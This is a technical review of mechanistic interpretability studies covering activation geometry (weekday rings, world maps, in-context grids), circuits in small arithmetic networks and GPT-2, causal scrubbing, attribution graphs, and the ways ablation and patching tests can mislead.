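Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B along the ring of weekdays. They averaged the activations in layer 28 of 32 for each of the seven correct answers and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

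Geometry explains why the straight line does badly. On a perfect ring of radius 1, the midpoint between two days separated by angle θ is cos(θ/2) from the centre. Thursday and Sunday are three steps apart, or about 154 degrees, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation of any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs differed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line; for months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

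The researchers conclude that the shape of the activations is the right guide for controlling the model. The experiment supports this for steering between days, but it is a weak test of whether the curve is meaningful along its whole length. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should name those days in order even if the stretches between them are meaningless. The researchers also made the edit near the output, where the model has little processing left to do.

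Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, therefore built the same kind of curve in layer 2. As they moved along it at a constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change in layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and these insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

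Earlier studies suggest that activations from ordinary text lie in such insensitive regions, in which case the arcs between the days would be unlike activations from ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues caution that this link needs more study. Part of the pattern also comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, though a weaker version remains without them.

Second, they looked for inputs that land on the arcs between days. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring represented time continuously, late Monday evening should lie almost halfway to Tuesday, about 25 degrees from the centre of Monday. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

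Steering confirmed that the small shifts don't encode the time. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction off the ring, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the test could detect a direction that affects the predicted time.

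The arcs don't represent uncertainty between days either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations inwards along one day's spoke. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the day was certain, but their angle to the nearest spoke was about the same. In ordinary web text, activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days, but most of that spread came from context that shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

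| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weekday activations form a ring in calendar order | Confirmed in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama models |
| The model reads the day from its position in the plane of the ring | Confirmed in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| The model calculates by moving around the ring | Refuted for Llama-3.1-8B, which adds ordinary numbers |
| Positions between two days represent the time of day or uncertainty about the day | Refuted for Llama-3.1-8B |

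Weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept, such as colour, would behave differently.

### Maps of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. On places not used to train the probes, the probe for the largest model explained 91 percent of the variation, and the plotted predictions form a recognizable world map.

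Because the probe learns from coordinates, the model itself might not represent any. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it might only represent which country a place is in. A probe could then compute

latitude = 47 × (in France) − 25 × (in Australia) + …

where each bracket is 1 or 0. This would put every French city at the centre of France, and the map would still look good from a distance.

To test whether the model encodes only which country a place is in, the researchers left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact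 position. If the model encoded only separate countries, the probe should have done worse, but the researchers note that the model could still use a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

A more basic objection is that a map can emerge from very simple statistics. Texts often mention neighbouring cities together, so counts of which names occur near each other contain some geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough relative positions from such counts and from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Llama-2's map is far more detailed, but that could happen without the model using the map.

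To find evidence that the model uses the probe's directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons with similar weights. They set two such "space neurons" in the 7-billion-parameter model to zero and listed the ten contexts where each edit hurt the prediction most. For example, zeroing one neuron made the word "Europe" about seven times less likely in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The contexts for the other neuron were mostly about climate, including the codes that classify tropical climates. These examples are consistent with a role in geography, but a neuron for "European" or "tropical" would produce them too.

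The evidence is stronger for time than for space. The researchers fixed one "time neuron" at a range of values while the model completed prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade, and they compared the effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer. They did not do this with the space neurons.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates, then edited the city's activation to make the probe's prediction more or less accurate. Edits that made it more accurate also improved the model's predictions of geographical words, such as the city's country, and the accuracy of a classifier that read the country from the last layer. Edits that made it less accurate worsened both.

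These results confirm that directions related to location can affect the output. It is still unclear whether the models use an internal map of coordinates, because moving an activation towards Paris's true position may also strengthen the representation of "in France", which is all the tasks require. The edits that improved accuracy also used the true coordinates, so they may have added information that the model lacked.

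### A grid of words learned from the prompt

A prompt can contain a shape that was not in the training data. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave a model a random walk on this grid, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and asked it to predict the next word. As the list grew, a PCA plot of the model's average activation for each word came to look like the grid, and the model's predictions became more accurate shortly afterwards. Park and colleagues took this to mean that reorganizing the activations allowed the model to do the task.

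*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post by Arditi, offers a simpler explanation. Previous-token heads mark each word with the one before it, so induction heads can copy whatever word followed "apple" earlier in the walk. Successive words in the walk are always neighbours, so the model can make a valid prediction this way without using the grid's structure.

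Arditi removed attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to valid next words. Removing 32 induction heads lowered accuracy from about 90 to 40 percent, but the grid was still visible. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to about 30 percent, and the grid lost its shape.

Arditi suggests that the previous-token heads create the grid as a side effect. They mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over a long walk, a word's average activation then becomes roughly

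new vector = own vector + average of its neighbours' vectors

Suppose four words A, B, C and D are in a row, and their original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so every pair has a dot product of 0. After mixing, the dot product of A with B is 1.5, with C it is 0.5, and with D it is 0, so words closer in the row have more similar vectors. Arditi applied one such step to 16 random vectors, and PCA showed a clear grid.

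Individual activations fit this explanation too. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the average activations for the two words. But previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't explain this delay.

Even if the grid is a side effect of mixing, later parts of the network might use it. Ransome tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by removing the three dimensions that contained most of the grid. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the grid dimensions and the previous-token heads together lowered accuracy more than removing either alone.

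| Study | Removed | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi | Nothing | about 90% |
| Arditi | 32 random heads | about 85% |
| Arditi | 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Arditi | 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Arditi | 2 previous-token heads | under 60% |
| Arditi | 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |
| Ransome | Nothing | 89.4% |
| Ransome | 3 random dimensions | 89.7% |
| Ransome | 3 grid dimensions | 69.5% |
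| Ransome | 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Ransome | 32 previous-token heads and 3 grid dimensions | 20% (chance is 18.8%) |

Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the previous-token heads help, though not all of it. The control is too weak to establish this. It removed three random dimensions out of 4,096, which contain almost no information, whereas the grid dimensions are those in which the 16 words differ most. Removing the grid dimensions makes the words harder to tell apart, which alone would hurt the predictions. A better control would remove dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but do not show a grid.

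Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, used stronger controls. They arranged 16 words both as a grid and as a ring, and made pairs of prompts, one from each arrangement, that ended on the same word. They then measured

contrast = average score of grid neighbours − average score of ring neighbours

The researchers patched the last token's activation from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. This moved the contrast 60 percent of the way to its grid value in layer 16 and 99 percent in layer 30. In late layers, the patch favoured even grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt, which the researchers regard as evidence against pure copying from the prompt.

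That inference is weak because the patched activation came from the grid prompt. A 1,400-word walk crosses each of the grid's 24 connections about 58 times on average, so the model could have copied the neighbours from earlier in that prompt. The patch would then transfer an answer that the induction heads had already computed.

The steering experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is less open to this objection. They averaged the last-token activations for each arrangement over 1,000 prompts, then added the difference between the averages to the activations for new ring prompts. Adding five times this difference moved the contrast 45 percent of the way towards the grid. A random direction of the same length moved it 2 percent, and a direction computed with shuffled grid and ring labels moved it about −1 percent. The model therefore has a general signal for which arrangement the prompt uses.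 But steering had much less effect on the specific neighbours that the prompt had never shown, which a true map of the grid should supply. They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole arrangement probably work together.

Predicting the next word in a walk is a poor test of whether a model uses a map, because copying can solve it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task from earlier work by Lepori and colleagues. After a random walk, the model has to name the word two places to the right of a given word. The answer never immediately follows the given word in the walk, so simple copying gives the wrong answer.

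Models do poorly on this task when given only the walk and a few example pairs. Performance improved when Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with the words in different places. But probes recovered the grid from the activations equally well with and without demonstrations.

The researchers then erased the grid information by removing the dimensions that a probe used, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this 20 times. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions with edits of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, erasing the grid lowered the probability of the correct word more than the control did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations. The model can therefore build an equally clear grid with and without demonstrations but rely on it much more with them. Even with this control, the erased dimensions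 may have held other useful information, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating candidate words.

The grid is clearly present in the activations. It is unclear whether the models use it to predict the next word, because induction explains most of the performance and Ransome's test does not separate the grid from the words' identities. For the harder task, there is good evidence that the models partly use the grid after demonstrations.

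### Telling a used shape from a by-product

A shape that would appear regardless of the model's task is weak evidence that the model uses it. Sixteen random vectors form a grid after one round of mixing, and word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough map. Wurgaft et al. and Gupta et al. also cite work that traces the weekday ring to statistics of the training text. The ring still matters, because Mistral uses it to determine the day. But a plot should be compared with what simple statistics would produce, just as a label for an SAE feature should be compared with labels for random directions.

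A causal test also needs a task that the model can't solve without the shape. A model can solve the next-word task by copying, without using a grid, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it can recognize the country instead of using coordinates. A better task gives different answers depending on whether the model uses the shape or a simpler substitute. Month questions do this when different sums lead to the same answer.

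Finally, the edit should change only the property that makes the shape interesting. For the world map, a researcher could ask the model which of two cities in the same country, such as Lille and Lyon, is farther north. If the model uses latitude, moving Lyon's activation far enough north along the probe's latitude direction should change the answer from Lille to Lyon, but the model should still place both cities in France. Edits of the same size along other directions that distinguish French cities should not have this effect. If intermediate positions are also meaningful, the answer should switch roughly when Lyon's edited latitude passes Lille's.

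## Circuit diagrams and algorithms read from weights and activations

A circuit diagram is a claim about how a network computes its outputs, which is hard to test because different procedures can produce the same outputs. Researchers have the best chance of distinguishing these procedures in small networks trained on arithmetic, where they can run every possible input.

### Adding numbers on a circle

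In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 6 hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Plots of its activations for every pair of inputs showed regular waves. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, they found that the network relied on only 5 of the 56 possible frequencies. They concluded that the network places numbers on circles and adds their angles.

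For modulus *p* and frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/p. In their account, the network represents each number *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), then combines two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It uses these values to score each candidate answer *c* as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct, and adds the scores from all its frequencies. The table shows 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock with two frequencies.

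| Candidate | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The first frequency barely separates 2 from its neighbours, but the second rules them out.

Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced its prediction error by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the sum. Keeping only these directions halved the network's error, and deleting them made its predictions worse than random guessing.

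### A second procedure behind the same picture

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the procedure above the Clock, and found that networks with fixed, uniform attention seemed to use another, which they called the Pizza. Instead of adding angles, it averages the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies on the line through 1 and 7, as does the midpoint of nearly every other pair that adds up to 2. The network can work out the answer from the line. Its scores are

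|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. All the lines cross at the centre, so the network cannot use that midpoint to identify the right answer. Unlike the Clock account, the Pizza account therefore predicts errors for pairs that are nearly opposite.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's number representations to a single circle. The uniform-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The full uniform-attention network makes up for these errors by combining several circles. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the uniform-attention network's outputs, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

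The numbers formed circles in both networks, so a reader could not have told the two procedures apart from that picture. Removing frequencies could not have distinguished them either, because both procedures depend on a few frequencies.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined a published network of each kind. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had added the two points but not their angles. The disc is good evidence that attention has not added the angles by that stage. It is weaker evidence that the later steps are the same in both networks, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs still need an explanation.

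*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general account that covers both procedures. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves one candidate. The account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which the researchers confirmed in several architectures. But it is also harder to refute because it doesn't specify how the network computes each step.

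A picture can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. In networks trained on modular multiplication, earlier studies found that nearly all frequencies mattered, which suggested a less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Discrete logarithms turn modular multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³, which is 5. When the researchers used the transform that matches this structure, only a few frequencies remained.

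### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Its main network learned to combine any two of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Each shuffle *g* can be written as a matrix ρ(g), and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. An irreducible representation is a system of such matrices that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which is why circles appear.

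Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and gives each candidate *c* the score

trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Scores from two irreducible representations explained 85 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the larger representation of the combined shuffle made the network worse than guessing.

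In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They noticed that each neuron gives the same value to every shuffle in the same coset, a family of shuffles such as those that move object 1 to position 5.

Suppose the first shuffle moves object 1 to position *k*, and the second fills position 5 with whatever was in position *m*. Object 1 ends up in position 5 only if *k* = *m*. A neuron can detect this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then subtracting the value for *m* from the value for *k*.

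| k | m | Difference | After ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

ReLU makes the last case look like a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, even without retraining. Across 128 networks, the change reduced the average error from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. Also as the account predicts, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent.

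Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions are weak evidence for the account. They propose a third explanation that includes parts of both earlier ones, in which the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors and the neurons compare every pair of vectors in the set.

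To compare the explanations, they turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the idealized network's margin (how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next best) and a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 7, the real network may still be right, but the program cannot guarantee it.

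Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 networks. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to test every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and in many of these the researchers found parts that did not fit the explanation. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because the explanation has to account for the network's weights closely enough to rule out errors. A failed guarantee is weaker evidence against it, since the program might have used unnecessarily loose limits. Both earlier research groups found that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, and this finding has held up well. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*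 that training leads to this result in a simplified network that squares its activations instead of using ReLU.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off just after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary".

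The diagram includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and describes a three-step procedure. First, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, either directly or through the match-and-copy mechanism of induction heads. Next, a second group passes this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads, called name movers, away from "John". Finally, the name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also contains heads that work against the name movers, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

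The researchers measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. They used three tests:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform about as well as the whole model. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, and the difference in score fell by only 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of it.
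- Completeness: removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should have similar effects. This held for many sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where the results differed by as much as 3.09.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible, and all 26 passed a threshold of 1 percent of the full score.

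The completeness result shows that the diagram leaves out something that matters when parts of the circuit are missing. Later work found that the faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the other heads.

The circuit has nevertheless helped researchers make successful predictions. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads to name the colour of an object in a list. The model often picked the wrong colour, and the heads that suppress the wrong name in the original circuit were not suppressing the wrong colours. When the researchers made four heads behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent.

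Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences in which both names appear twice. A procedure that eliminates repeated names should fail on these sentences, but the circuit still favoured the correct name. The three-step description of the heads therefore needs revising, and it is less useful than the heads themselves.

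### Swapping everything that should not matter

Ablating the heads outside a circuit tests whether the remaining heads are enough to perform the task, but not whether they carry the information the diagram assigns to them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. If a hypothesis is right about what each component represents, many activations should be interchangeable between inputs, and the method swaps all of these activations at once.

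Suppose a model receives three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C does not matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test proceeds as follows:

1. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
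2. Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into A and B. For example, anything A receives from the second and third numbers can come from a random input.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The result is

share recovered = (error with shuffled labels − error after swaps) / (error with shuffled labels − original error)

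Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, as in "(())". An earlier analysis had suggested that three heads supply the relevant information. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. This hypothesis recovered 93 percent of performance. Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information lowered the figure to 88 percent, adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84 percent, and adding both lowered it to 72 percent. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so errors in the details are more likely to show up.

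The second case was a two-layer language model with induction heads. The simple match-and-copy account recovered only 35 percent of performance on web text where induction should often help.

The researchers then refined the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and to let what it searches for and copies depend on the first attention layer as well as the current token. They also accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The new hypothesis recovered 86 percent. The simple account therefore needs revising for ordinary text, although the heads do match and copy on repeated random tokens. The refined account still needs a separate test, because a high score does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right.

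### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a way to draw a circuit diagram for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method starts by training a transcoder, which resembles an SAE, to replace the model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights fixed at their original values and add terms that correct the transcoder's errors, so the output matches the original model's exactly.

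With the attention weights and other scaling factors fixed, features affect each other through simple sums. The arrow from one feature to another then has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

The researchers remove weak arrows and group similar features by hand. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

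The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are hypotheses about Claude. The researchers tested them by editing the corresponding directions in Claude itself. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirms that an intermediate representation of the state affects the answer to this prompt. In another case, Claude activated features for "rabbit" before writing a line of verse that ended in that word, and suppressing those features made it end the line with a different rhyme. Some of the edits set features to negative multiples of their normal values, so, like the Golden Gate Bridge edit, they are weak evidence of how Claude normally uses those features.

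The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often they found a graph useful, not how often its arrows passed a causal test. The method also holds attention weights fixed, so the graphs don't show how the model computes them and can miss the important step if it occurs there.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is still limited. In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues worked with Anthropic researchers to release an open-source version of the method, which reproduced the Dallas result in Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google. For sums such as 36 + 59, Anthropic's graphs showed one path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. While studying sums of months, Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama that fit this account, since the activity of some repeats every 10 numbers.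 However, their study used different methods and a different model.

### Small networks compared with language models

| Claim | Network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on a few frequencies | Small networks for modular addition | Confirmed |
| The network adds angles, as in the Clock | Small networks with standard attention | Unresolved |
| The network multiplies matrices to combine shuffles | Small networks for shuffles | Revised: neurons use parts of the matrices, but combine them differently |
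| The network combines shuffles by checking cosets | Small networks for shuffles | Revised: neurons do respond to cosets, but this does not fully explain the answers |
| Twenty-six heads find the indirect object by eliminating the repeated name | GPT-2 small | Revised: the heads do most of the work, but the circuit is incomplete and the description too simple |
| Induction heads match one token and copy the next | Two-layer language model | Revised for ordinary text |
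| The model identifies Texas before answering "Austin" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Confirmed for this prompt |

The confirmed claim about Claude covers one intermediate step on one prompt, which makes it much narrower than the claims about small networks. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried to explain a network's answers to all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A full explanation of how Claude answers geography questions would be much harder to confirm.

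Complete explanations of small networks can do well under strict tests. One researcher reported that the modular addition results had held up quite well under a version of causal scrubbing. One of the method's authors was pessimistic about language models, and in a later review doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. The review described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which had led the team to abandon the field within months. It recommended judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task instead. By that standard, the edit to GPT-2 medium was a success, even though the circuit that suggested it was incomplete.

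## When the causal test itself misleads

Causal tests can also be wrong. Ablating a component may change nothing even though the network relies on it, and a patch may produce the predicted change for a reason unrelated to the claim. Both errors have known remedies, though some require a lot of resources.

### Backups and counterweights

Suppose that units A and B both detect wheels, and a network computes

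car score = the larger of A and B

| Units removed | A | B | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two units can each do the same job, a researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing a unit that isn't connected to anything would give the same result, so single ablations can't distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit.

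Language models have backups too, such as the backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This also happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training text. In outline, they calculated

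self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own direct contribution

If an ablation removes a direct contribution of 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still had a small effect. Ablation therefore tends to underestimate the contribution of such heads rather than miss it completely.

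Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components credited with "self-repair" were already opposing the signal before the ablation, rather than reacting to damage. Suppose one component adds 4 to a score and a later one subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, as if another component had compensated for the loss.

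To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. A backup should stay flat until the signal disappears and then jump, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 changed reliably with the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. These proportions may not hold for other components, because the researchers had selected ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation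 in an image model also depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the edit.

The remedy is to remove components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main components first and then ranks the others by

growth = effect of removing the component after the main ones are gone − its effect in the intact network

In the wheel example, B grows by 4 − 0 = 4 after A is gone, while the unconnected unit does not grow. On GPT-2's name task, the method found the known backup heads.

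### Replacement values that never occur

Ablating a unit by setting it to zero can make it look important even when it carries no information about the input. For example, if a unit has an activation of 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10, setting the unit to zero shifts the next layer's result by 10 and may ruin the output.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider it more principled to replace an activation with its average or with its value on another prompt, though they don't prescribe one method for every question. These replacements keep the network closer to its normal states and remove only information that varies between prompts. But they aren't always safe, since the average of the seven weekday activations, for instance, lies near the centre of the weekday ring, far from the activation for any day.

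In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that three popular kinds of edit commonly produce activations unlike natural ones: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and patching along a learned direction. The difference from natural activations is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases with known harmful edits, so researchers can check methods for detecting them.

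### A direction that works only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction can activate an unused pathway. This kind of patch changes only an activation's position along a direction *v* of length one:

new activation = old activation + (source position − old position) × v

Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input *x*, it sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals *x*. Unit h₁ is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. Unit h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries the value of *x* to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

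| Patched | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch gives the same output as patching h₃. The two inputs have different positions on the diagonal because h₁ differs, but moving along the diagonal also changes h₂, which affects the output. The patch therefore links two units that have no joint effect in normal use.

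A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for such combinations. It compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so the rest of the model ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that tells GPT-2 which of two names came first in the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. They measured

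effect = 1 − (preference for the correct name after the patch) / (preference before)

| Patched | Feed-forward block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

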